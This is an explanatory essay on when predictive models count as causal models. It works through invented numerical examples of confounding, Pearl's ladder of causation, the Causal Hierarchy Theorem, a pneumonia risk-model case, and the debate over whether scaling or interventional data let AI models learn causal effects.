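# When a predictive model counts as a causal model: training on observations and training on interventions

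## Observing, intervening, and what a causal model is

A predictive model takes the known facts of a case and returns a probability, or a best guess, for an unknown one. A causal model also predicts what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the system. Statisticians have long distinguished the two, and the slogan "correlation does not imply causation" is a warning against using a model built for prediction to guide action. Some machine-learning researchers now argue that the difference lies mostly in the training data, so that a predictor becomes a causal model once it learns from the results of deliberate actions. Whether they are right depends partly on how learning works and partly on what "causal model" means, since researchers use the term for models with quite different capabilities.

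### Seeing and setting

A visit to the doctor is evidence of illness because sick people go to the doctor, but the visit doesn't make them ill. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses this example, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are ill, and that 80 of them see a doctor this week, along with 45 of the 900 healthy people, who go for check-ups. Of the 125 visitors, 80 are ill, or 64 per cent. Of the 875 people who stay at home, 20 are ill, or 2.3 per cent. A model that predicts illness from visits should use these percentages, but they would be wrong for predicting what would happen if the town closed the surgery. Illness would stay at 10 per cent rather than fall to 2.3, because the same 100 people would be ill. They would also be the ones ill if the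 town sent everyone to the doctor.

In standard notation, the predictor's figure is P(ill | visit) = 0.64, where P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X occurs, whatever caused X. Pearl added P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone sets X from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes. In the town, P(ill | do(visit)) = 0.10. Data are observational if X took its value in the usual course of events and interventional if someone set it.

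The mayor reversed cause and effect, since illness leads to the visit. Checking dates usually prevents this mistake, because an effect cannot come before its cause. A common cause is harder to detect. The philosopher of science James Woodward discusses the example of a barometer in *Causation and Manipulability*, his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. Seeing the needle drop is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down by hand tells you nothing about the weather. Hazard (2021), in *Causal vs Predictive Models, and the Causal Taboo*, gives a simplified social example in which children who listen to Mozart score higher on the SAT, the American college admission test, because Mozart in the house is a sign of a wealthy family and wealth raises scores. In this example, playing Mozart to a child would not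 raise the child's score.

Air pressure and family wealth are confounders in these examples, meaning that each affects both the outcome and the thing one might act on. Confounders are mainly a problem when they are missing from the records. If family wealth is recorded, one can compare rich children with other rich children, and the Mozart effect disappears.

A causal graph is a drawing of such assumptions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause (a "parent") to its effect. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The barometer's graph has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. Intervening on the needle means erasing the arrow into it and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

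Woodward argues that a freely chosen action is not always an intervention, although some philosophers have built theories of causation on the idea that it is. Suppose an experimenter reads the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match. The needle still predicts storms, but it doesn't cause them. Or suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because being treated cheers them up. Woodward therefore requires four things of an intervention on X if it is to reveal the effect of X on Y. It must take complete control of X. It must not influence Y by a route that bypasses X, as the cheering-up does. It must not result from something that influences Y by another route, as the experimenter's choice results from the air pressure. And it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged. These conditions matter for machines that learn by acting, because most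 of them choose their actions based on what they observe.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about a system into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). An association question, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease, has the form P(y | x). An intervention question, such as whether an aspirin will cure this headache, has the form P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y after someone sets x and then observes z. A counterfactual question, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache, has the form P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Another of Pearl's counterfactual examples is what Joe, who has two years of college and a known salary,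 would earn if he had finished.

On Pearl's account, information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one. A shop owner cannot work out from sales records alone what will happen if she doubles the price, because earlier price rises may have happened in different market conditions. A controlled trial cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, because nobody can rerun that patient's illness. A model that answers counterfactual questions, however, also answers questions about interventions and observations. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the same ladder and notes that the facts at one level almost never determine the facts at the next.

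Not everyone accepts the division between levels two and three. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), a paper in logic, reports the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that saying what an intervention would do already means reasoning about a situation that may never arise, so level two also involves counterfactual thinking and the boundary is unclear. The paper accepts that both levels involve counterfactual thinking but distinguishes them by the order of the steps. At level two, one intervenes and then conditions on what follows, while at level three, one conditions on what has already happened and then imagines an intervention that would have changed it. A doctor choosing a treatment reasons at level two, and a court deciding whether a treatment caused an injury reasons at level three. The distinction therefore matters in practice, even if its exact place on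 the ladder is debatable.

### Three standards

Researchers disagree about how many of these questions a model must answer to count as causal. A lawsuit described at the start of *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the differences between them. In the 2014 case, more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. One of the women in the paper's account is Juanita, aged 55. The forecasting question is whether she is likely to develop diabetes, given that she has started taking 80 mg of Lipitor a day. The backcasting question is whether she took Lipitor, given that she has diabetes. A good statistical model of similar patients answers both. The decision question is whether she should take the drug. Here the records may be a poor guide, because people who want a treatment may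 already differ in health from people who do not. The attribution question is whether the drug caused her diabetes, given that she took it and has the disease. Both events are already known, and only the relation between them is uncertain.

The least demanding standard is that a model leads to the right decision. We can call a model an effect predictor if it correctly predicts outcomes under each action in a stated set, whatever its inner structure. A table of results from a good randomised trial would qualify. The statistician Philip Dawid gives the best defence of this standard in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020). He imagines someone with a headache deciding whether to take two aspirins. Suppose the chance of a clear head within the hour is 0.7 with the tablets and 0.4 without them. If a lasting headache counts as a loss of 1 and a clear head as 0, the expected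 loss is 0.3 with aspirin and 0.6 without, so taking the aspirin is the better choice. Once these two probabilities are correct, no other fact about aspirin, such as its chemistry or what it did for anyone last week, could improve the decision. In general, a decision-maker needs only the distribution of outcomes under each available action, and Dawid thinks "assisted decision-making" is a better name than "causal inference" for most of the work in the field.

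Dawid also states precisely when ordinary records are enough to guide a decision. He distinguishes three regimes, in which someone imposes the treatment, someone withholds it, or events take their course. The records come from the third regime, but the decision is between the first two. If the outcome, given the treatment received, has the same distribution however the treatment came about, then P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)), and a forecaster's figures can be used for decisions without adjustment. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), an earlier overview of the approach, also treats "no confounding" as a relation between regimes. In the town of 1,000, this relation fails because the two probabilities differ, at 0.64 and 0.10.

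A causal Bayesian network has to do more. It consists of a causal graph and, for each variable, a rule giving its probabilities for every setting of its parents. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

To predict an intervention on one variable, one deletes that variable's factor, fixes its value, and keeps all the other factors.

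Schulte and Poupart give an example from hockey or soccer. A player is healthy or injured, and close to the goal or far from it; the goalie is healthy or unwell. Each of these has probability 1/2. The player shoots exactly when healthy and close, and scores exactly when shooting, healthy, close, and facing an unwell goalie. Suppose a coach who cannot see injuries watches a player shoot from close in. The player must be healthy to have shot, so only the goalie's condition is uncertain, and P(goal | close, shot) = 1/2. If the coach instead orders a close player to shoot, the order removes the arrow from health to shooting, so the shot is no longer evidence that the player is healthy. A goal still requires both a healthy player and an unwell goalie, so P(goal | close, do(shot)) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A coach who relied on the observed probability when ordering shots would expect twice as many goals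 as the team would score.

The same network also predicts the result of injuring the player or moving the player away from the goal, so it does more than an effect predictor. Two systems of equations in Woodward's encyclopedia entry show the difference. With numbers in place of his letters and chance disturbances set to zero, the first system is Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, and the second is Y = 2X and Z = 7X. When X is 1, both give Y = 2 and Z = 7. They also agree for every other value of X, including values that someone sets, so they are equally good effect predictors for actions on X. But if someone holds X at 1 and forces Y to 0, the first system gives Z = 1 and the second still gives Z = 7. For Woodward, the system that correctly predicts the result of that intervention represents the causal facts.

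This puts him closest to the middle standard, though he uses equations where others use probabilities. He requires a model to be right about interventions on the variables it relates, and he also requires its relations to hold steady when other things change. Woodward (1997) makes this second property, invariance, part of what it is to explain something. Dawid does not think every case requires going this far. He reads Pearl's causal Bayesian networks as allowing intervention on every observable variable, and each added intervention requires assumptions that need their own justification. For example, a coach does not need the assumptions about intervening on a player's injury if nobody is going to injure the player deliberately.

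The most demanding standard is the structural causal model. It replaces each probability rule with an equation in which a variable depends on its parents and on unobserved background factors, and all the chance comes from those factors. With these equations, one can reason about a single past case by inferring the background factors from what happened, changing the equation for the action, and recalculating.

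Interventional data do not determine which structural equations are right. Suppose a trial finds that half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Half of all patients might recover whether or not they take the drug, or half might recover only with it and the other half only without it. Both explanations fit the trial perfectly, but for a patient who took the drug and recovered, the chance of recovery without it is 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Dawid and Musio conclude more generally that a structural causal model predicts the effects of actions no better than a model with plain probabilities. Deciding whether a drug caused a particular patient's outcome does require counterfactuals, but they warn that the answers remain somewhat arbitrary, and that further information can reduce this arbitrariness but generally not remove it. In the Lipitor case, the court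 was willing to consider whether 80 mg doses could cause diabetes, but held that the women whose cases it examined had not established that the drug caused theirs.

Pearl still insists on structural models. He considers counterfactuals the building blocks of scientific thinking and of legal and moral judgement, and he thinks they can be calculated only from structural equations or their properties. If he is right that science needs counterfactuals, a model that covers only interventions leaves out something important, though it can still be used to answer every question Juanita had before she took her first tablet.

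It is less clear whether models that meet the more demanding standards can be learned from data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) includes a table comparing types of model. According to the table, purely statistical models cannot predict the effects of interventions, causal graphs can do so but cannot answer counterfactual questions, and structural models can do both. Under "learn from data", only the statistical model is marked "yes", and the causal models are marked with a question mark.

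### The claim that predictors can be causal

*The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024) is about robots and other agents that must act in physical surroundings. These agents need a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, usually given the agent's actions. Gupta and colleagues think several misconceptions hold the field back, including the idea that predictive models cannot be causal.

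In reply, they grant that the supposed misconception holds some truth for models trained only on observational data, because confounding can bias predictions about specific actions. But they say it does not apply to a model trained on "active intervention data", which allows the model to show causal properties, and they add that reinforcement-learning models are inherently causal. They conclude that a predictive model can count as causal, given suitable algorithms and data, even if its builders never used an explicit causal theory.

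The hockey example also illustrates the terms used in the part about reinforcement learning. The *state* is the player's situation, here their health, their distance from the goal and the condition of the goalie. The player picks an *action*, to shoot or to pass, and receives a *reward*, here a goal. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action from what the player has observed, such as "shoot when healthy and close". Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In *online* reinforcement learning, the player learns from their own attempts. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed record of attempts, often someone else's, and the policy that produced the record is the *behaviour policy*. Under *partial observability*, the learner sees only some of the state, as when the coach cannot tell who is injured. The learner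 may then see different parts of the state than the player who made the record did.

Gupta and colleagues call this kind of learning causal because an agent has to grasp the consequences of its actions to find a good policy, even if that grasp is only implicit in the policy. They apply this reasoning to reinforcement learning in general, which is broader than their own account supports. They say that offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed dataset, faces the same problem as traditional causal modelling. If so, a learner in the coach's position is subject to the same confounding that they acknowledge in observational data. The case for online learning is much stronger, though it also depends on what the agent can observe of the causes of its own behaviour.

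The claim's plausibility also depends on which standard they have in mind. They describe causal models as accurate predictors of the consequences of "all possible actions", which is an effect predictor with the widest possible set of actions. Elsewhere they ask for a world model that predicts "counterfactual consequences", which sounds like Pearl's third level. In their example, a robot is putting away a cup, and the model should predict that the cup will break if the robot skips the step of opening the drawer. If the robot is still planning its moves, Dawid would call this hypothetical rather than counterfactual, because no known fact contradicts it yet, and an effect predictor can handle it. The claim is therefore most plausible on the weakest standard. It would be much harder to defend as a claim about structural models, because even perfect interventional data are consistent with both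 stories about the drug trial.

The opposing view is that a model with these abilities is no longer purely a predictor. In the usual machine-learning sense, a predictor fits a function to data from some process and forecasts more data from the same process. On this view, a model that can also tell its user what would happen if someone intervened in that process contains causal information, and calling it a predictive model hides where that information came from. Pearl similarly argues that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world beyond them, stays at the level of association whatever its training objective. Hazard also argues that good statistics gives robust predictions, but that these cannot guide an intervention without a causal model relating the variables.

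Some who hold this view also say, wrongly it seems, that the language of probability cannot express a causal question. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defends ordinary probability notation as adequate for questions of both association and causal influence, and Dawid's regimes show one way to use it for both. Suppose the town's records had a column saying whether each person went to the doctor by choice or on the mayor's orders. A standard predictor trained on both kinds of row would learn that 64 per cent of the voluntary visitors are ill and 10 per cent of the conscripts. The second figure is P(ill | do(visit)), so the predictor would have learned a causal effect by ordinary curve-fitting. But if the mayor never gave the order, there are no rows for conscripts, and the notation cannot supply them. The learner then has to get the 10 per cent from an assumption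 about how the two regimes are related, and Dawid and Musio point out that such assumptions are generally untestable in practice.

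## Why confounding limits a model trained only on observations

Most training data include no cases where someone assigned a treatment regardless of the recipient's condition. A hospital's records, for example, usually show only which patients the doctors chose to treat and how they fared. A model trained on such records can predict the hospital's outcomes as well as the records allow and still get even the direction of a treatment's effect wrong.

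### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, half severely and half mildly. Their doctors judge severity at the bedside but never record it. They treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50 per cent recover with treatment and 30 per cent without it. Among mild patients, 90 per cent recover with treatment and 80 per cent without it. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 10 in mild ones.

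| | Treated | of whom recover | Untreated | of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The records contain only the bottom row. Going by that row, treated patients do worse than untreated ones by 12 points. This happens because severe cases make up 80 per cent of the treated group and only 20 per cent of the untreated group:

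P(recover | treated) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recover | untreated) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

If the hospital treated everyone, or no one, the patients in question would be half severe and half mild, and the weights would change accordingly:

P(recover | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recover | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

So the treatment raises recovery by 15 percentage points. With the doctors choosing whom to treat as they do now, 640 of the 1,000 patients recover. If an administrator concluded from the records that the treatment was harmful and stopped it, only 550 would recover, whereas treating everyone would raise the number to 700. If the doctors had recorded severity, an analyst could have corrected for it.

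Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical drug that helps the quarter of the population with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant people show. Survival is 74 per cent among those who take the drug and 32 per cent among those who don't, an apparent gain of 42 percentage points. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one took it. The raw comparison is misleading because the doctors correctly give the drug mostly to people it helps.

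### Why more data and larger models converge on the wrong number

One might hope that a more powerful learner would see through this. Suppose a model receives one fact about each patient in the first hospital, treated or untreated, and returns a probability q of recovery. A common way to train such a model is to minimise its log loss, a penalty of −ln q for each patient who recovers and −ln(1 − q) for each who does not, so that confident mistakes cost the most. Since 58 per cent of treated patients recover, the average penalty for a treated patient is

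L(q) = −0.58 ln q − 0.42 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.58/q + 0.42/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below 0.58, zero at 0.58 and positive above it, so the loss has a single lowest point, at the observed recovery rate. The same calculation for untreated patients puts the lowest point at 0.70. Squared error, another common penalty, is lowest at the same two values.

A model has a higher loss when it predicts the correct causal answers than when it predicts the observed recovery rates. For treated patients, a model that predicted 0.70, the chance of recovery if the hospital treated everyone, would have an average loss of 0.713, compared with 0.680 for a model that predicted the observed rate of 0.58. For untreated patients, the average loss would be 0.658 for the causal answer of 0.55 and 0.611 for the observed rate of 0.70. Training would therefore move a model away from the correct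 effects even if it started with them.

More data reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias from confounding. With 500 treated patients, the estimate typically differs from 58 per cent by about two points, and with 500,000 it differs by less than a tenth of a point. A larger network doesn't help either, because a very small model can already learn the two numbers involved. Testing the model on new records from the hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same doctors treated those patients by the same habits.

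More detailed records reduce the error from confounding only if they indicate how sick each patient was. A large model given age and blood pressure could learn the recovery rate for treated 70-year-olds with low blood pressure, but this is still the rate among people whom doctors chose to treat. If the additional inputs reveal most of what the doctors saw, much of the error may disappear. The improvement would come from the recorded information, though a large model would be better at using it.

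### Two hospitals with identical records

This matters largely because an analyst cannot tell from the records that something is missing. In a hypothetical second hospital, the disease has only one form and doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat. Half of the patients get the treatment, and 58 per cent of them recover, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Here the treatment really is harmful, and it lowers the recovery rate by 12 percentage points.

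In both hospitals, 29 per cent of patients are treated and recover, 21 per cent are treated and don't recover, 35 per cent recover untreated, and 15 per cent are untreated and stay ill. The two sets of records therefore match, apart from chance variation that shrinks as the number of records grows. A predictor trained on either set gives a recovery rate of 58 per cent for treated patients and 70 per cent for untreated patients. In the second hospital, these are the rates that treating and not treating patients would produce. In the first, treatment helps patients recover, even though the predictor's figures make it look harmful.

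Any method that uses only these records must return the same estimate for both hospitals. The true effects, plus 15 points and minus 12, are 27 points apart, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 13.5 points in at least one of them. A better estimate requires other knowledge, such as how the doctors decide. Analysts often assume that no unrecorded common cause exists, but the two hospitals show why they can't check that assumption from the records. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) states more generally that "there is no test for confounding".

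### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the two invented hospitals are typical, in a result called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. It concerns Pearl's three levels of question. They assume that some structural causal model produced the data and compare it with rivals, which are other structural models of the same observed variables. A higher level "collapses" into the one below if every rival that agrees with the true model on all the lower-level facts must also agree with it on the higher-level ones. Anyone who knew all the lower-level facts could then work out the higher-level ones. According to the theorem, the levels almost never collapse.

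In the theorem, "almost never" means that if we draw a structural model at random from all those with a given finite set of observed variables, the probability that any level collapses is zero, under any smooth distribution over the models. Exceptions can still exist, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, although the probability of that is zero. Bareinboim and colleagues give an exception in which a coin toss fixes X, and Y copies X. Observations and experiments together determine everything about that system, including counterfactuals.

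But they need the word "almost" only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, because for every model there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects. If the observed variables are related in any way, this second model is easy to build by letting a single hidden factor determine all of them and removing every influence of one on another. In the hospital example, each patient would arrive with a hidden type that determines both whether the doctors treat them and whether they recover. With the right mix of types, the model produces exactly the same records, but the treatment has no effect and 64 per cent of patients recover whatever the hospital decides. The same records therefore fit an effect of plus 15 points, minus 12 or zero.

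A treatment can have an effect even when the records show no association between it and recovery. In another example from the same work, half of the patients get a treatment, and half of each group recover. The records would look the same if the treatment did nothing or if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment but none of them received it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50 to 75 per cent.

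The theorem has no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention, but it does have them for counterfactuals. Nature may not draw its mechanisms from a smooth distribution, so the systems people care about might all be among those exceptions. This objection has some force, although *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a measure of size that doesn't involve probability. It shows that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of structural models, which is topology's term for a set that is negligibly small in terms of how its members are spread out.

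The theorem shows that some causal questions, but not necessarily all, can't be answered from the lower-level facts alone. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of the work in their field is finding which modest assumptions, added to observational data, are enough to answer a causal question. The theorem does imply that a larger dataset or a faster computer can't replace those assumptions.

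### Accurate predictions that mislead doctors

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project that came close to acting on a misleading pattern. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American programme trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

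A less accurate system in the same project produced rules that people could read. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Without hospital treatment, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the prediction to decide which patients to treat as outpatients might have sent them home.

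The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and kept them out of the planned clinical trial. They could have fixed that fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar faults that nobody could see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and there would have been no readable rule to reveal the mistake. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible number that a person could change.

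Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate kind of readable model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same research and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. On the 4,352 patients they had set aside for testing, the model achieved an AUC of 0.857, the best of the methods they compared. Such a test cannot expose the asthma problem, because the asthmatics in the test group had also received the care that kept them alive.

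This case differs slightly from the invented hospital, whose records include the treatment but not the doctors' reason for giving it. The pneumonia model had no input for intensive care, so its figure for asthmatics was their death rate under the care they usually received. The hospital needed their death rate if it sent them home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)), but had few cases to learn it from if asthmatics nearly always went to intensive care. Whether the model was wrong therefore depends on its use. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

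If a hospital had sent asthmatics home, the resulting deaths would at least have contradicted the forecast. But acting on a prediction can also cause harm by making it come true. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments then make default more likely. *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, takes this example from research on "performative prediction", the study of forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict.

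Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) have studied accurate predictions that harm patients when doctors act on them. In an invented example, a clinic has always given every patient a gruelling treatment. With it, 40 per cent of frail patients and 80 per cent of robust ones survive, and a model trained on the clinic's records predicts these rates. The clinic then decides to spare patients the treatment if their predicted chance of survival is below 50 per cent. Without it, only 10 per cent of frail patients survive, so 30 more in every 100 die under the new policy.

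Yet the model now looks better than before. If the two groups are equally large, its AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.85, because more of the patients it ranked as likely to die now die. A careful auditor would notice that the model predicted 40 per cent survival for frail patients and only 10 per cent survived. But if the clinic retrains the model on the latest records, the prediction falls to 10 per cent and the discrepancy disappears. The new predictions match the outcomes exactly, but they make the treatment look pointless for frail patients, although it would quadruple their chance of survival.

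### The dispute over scaling

The largest AI models are first trained to predict a fixed body of data, as this section has described. Many researchers expect such models to keep improving as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, reject the idea that these additions will eventually solve every decision problem. The post *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* develops this objection for large neural networks. It dates from the time of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, but its argument does not depend on the size of those models.

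A model is causally confused, in the post's terms, if it is mistaken about which parts of its environment cause which others. The post's example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines. A model given data on the clothes and the purchases but not the weather can predict ice cream purchases from shorts quite well. But if its task were to sell this person ice cream, it might recommend wearing shorts, which would not increase sales.

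The first half of the argument is that more varied data does not solve the problem of confounding. Suppose someone in shorts buys ice cream 90 per cent of the time when it is sunny and 25 per cent of the time when it isn't. The best forecast from shorts alone then depends on how often it is sunny when people wear shorts. If 80 per cent of shorts days are sunny in one town and 20 per cent in another, the right forecasts are 77 per cent and 38 per cent. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts days from both towns, without town labels, will predict 57.5 per cent and be wrong by 19.5 points in each. Collecting more data from the second town only shifts the average. The post weights the two rates by how often it is sunny overall, rather than how often it is sunny when people wear shorts, but the argument still holds with the correct weight. According to the post, the model needs either training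 data with the same mix of weather as the place where people will use it, or labels showing where each record came from.

This part of the argument conflates two problems that have different remedies. Labelling the data by town would fix the forecasts, since the model could learn 77 per cent for one town and 38 per cent for the other. But a model could forecast perfectly in every town and still be wrong about how handing out shorts would affect ice cream sales. According to the post, that effect is probably weak or even slightly negative, because a person in shorts is already cooler.

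The second half of the argument is that developers train models on static data and then use them to make decisions, which create situations that the training data did not contain. The post concludes that causal confusion is likely to prevent scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent them from understanding those concepts, and less likely still to prevent them from being highly competent. It presents this as a possibility that needs testing, and calls for experiments on whether large models are causally confused and whether they become less so as they grow.

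The most important objection in the comments is that text is an unusual kind of observation. People often write about causes, so a model that learns to predict their writing has to pick up general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes the tides. The commenter thought a model with such knowledge could make reasonable guesses about the results of its own actions, and pointed out that people also learn most of their science from books, without running controlled experiments. A respondent defending the post accepted that models would learn to imitate causal talk, but doubted that they would apply it robustly or that it would govern their internal reasoning. The commenter cited GPT-3's success on mathematical word problems that nobody had specifically trained it on, and the respondent answered that doing well on a certain range of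 problems is different from being able to do mathematics.

Under the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, answering a question about interventions requires information about interventions. A library contains plenty of it, so the theorem does not settle this exchange in the post's favour. Suppose that researchers run a randomised trial of the treatment in the first hospital and report that 70 per cent of patients recovered with it and 55 per cent without. A model that learns this result has two numbers that it could not have got from any quantity of the hospital's own records. The report counts as interventional data about the treatment because somebody carried out the trial, even though the model did not. So a language model does not learn only from observations, at least about matters on which people have experimented and published. But for most practical questions no such trial exists. Another commenter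 noted that a model might master the formal methods of causal inference and still lack the data to apply them, because the variables needed to remove the confounding will usually be missing.

Confounding remains a problem even if a deep network can infer that hidden variables exist, because static data can't establish which hidden variables, or which values for them, are correct. Given enough records of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, a network might infer that all three share an unseen cause. In the hospital example, a network could represent the possibility that doctors respond to unrecorded severity, but doing so would not lower its loss, because a model with no hidden cause fits the records equally well.

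A preference for simplicity may close this gap when a hidden cause has many effects, but it fails in the hospital example. One commenter argued that training rewards a model for compressing its data, and that false causal patterns compress data poorly, so a model that keeps growing should discard them and keep the true structure. This is plausible for a cause like sunshine, since one variable can replace separate links among shorts, sunscreen, ice cream and crowded beaches. In the hospital, a model with no hidden cause needs only three numbers, which are the share of patients treated and the two recovery rates. The true model needs seven, which are the share of severe cases, the share of patients treated at each of the two severity levels, and the recovery rate for each combination of severity and treatment. A learner that preferred the shorter description would wrongly conclude that the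 treatment does harm.

Further training might also repair the confusion after the fact. A commenter asked why a model could not fail at first, when it starts making decisions, and then learn from its failures. The reply was that continued training on new static data may just teach the model whatever misleading correlations those data contain. Training on the results of the model's own actions would be better, but the post leaves open whether a practical amount of it would be enough. A later piece, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, draws the same distinction and suggests that developers are in some way "scaling the wrong thing", because they train models to predict a static internet dataset, while a model that deals with users and the world has to predict what follows from its own actions, P(X | do(A)).

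## When observational data are enough

The first hospital's records gave the wrong answer because they left out how ill each patient was, which the doctors had seen and acted on. With that information added, the same records give the right answer without an experiment. Observational data can therefore support causal conclusions, but only with an assumption about how people chose the actions in the records. The main difficulty is knowing whether that assumption is true.

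### When seeing equals doing

Schulte and Poupart prove a short lemma about this. Take a causal Bayesian network that contains an action A, and a set of recorded variables X that includes every direct cause of A. Then for any outcome Y,

P(Y | x, A = a) = P(Y | x, do(A = a))

The proof uses the rule that an intervention on A deletes A's own factor, P(a | parents of A), from the network's product. Cases with the same x and a also have the same values for A's parents, so this factor is the same number in all of them. P(Y | x, a) is the share of these cases in which Y occurs. Deleting the factor divides the probability of every case by the same number, which doesn't change that share.

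In the hospital, half of the patients are severe, the doctors treat 80 per cent of those, and half of the treated ones recover. In the records, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of all patients are severe and treated, and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 are severe, treated and recover, so the recovery rate is 50 per cent. If the hospital treated everyone, the 0.8 would become 1 in both products, giving 0.25 out of 0.50, the same rate. Schulte and Poupart developed the lemma for reinforcement-learning agents, which may know every cause of their own actions, but it applies equally to a table of patients.

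The lemma only covers combinations of case and action that occur in the data. In the hockey example, the coach's predictions went wrong because he couldn't see injuries. Once he records players' health, a healthy player close to the goal scores with probability 1/2 whether the coach watches the shot or orders it. But injured players never shoot, so he can't learn from the records what would happen if one did. Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of receiving each action.

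### Back-door adjustment

The lemma gives a separate recovery rate for each level of severity, and an administrator deciding whether to treat everyone needs the overall rate. Writing z for severity, and Σ for a sum over its levels,

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | z, do(a)) × P(z | do(a))

= Σ P(y | z, a) × P(z)

The first line splits the patients by severity. The second replaces "do(a)" with "a" in the recovery rate, which the lemma allows, and drops "do(a)" from the severity term because treating a patient can't change how ill they were on arrival. If the records include severity, they contain all the remaining quantities, so an analyst can calculate the true recovery rates, 70 per cent with treatment and 55 per cent without it. The raw comparison is wrong because it weights the severity groups by P(z | a) instead of P(z).

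Another method, which many medical studies use in some form, gives the same answer. A patient's propensity score is the probability that someone with their recorded characteristics gets the treatment. The score is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones, so each treated severe patient stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 severe patients, and each treated mild patient for 1/0.2 = 5 mild ones. The 200 recoveries among treated severe patients then count as 250, and the 90 among treated mild patients count as 450, for a total of 700 recoveries per 1,000 patients.

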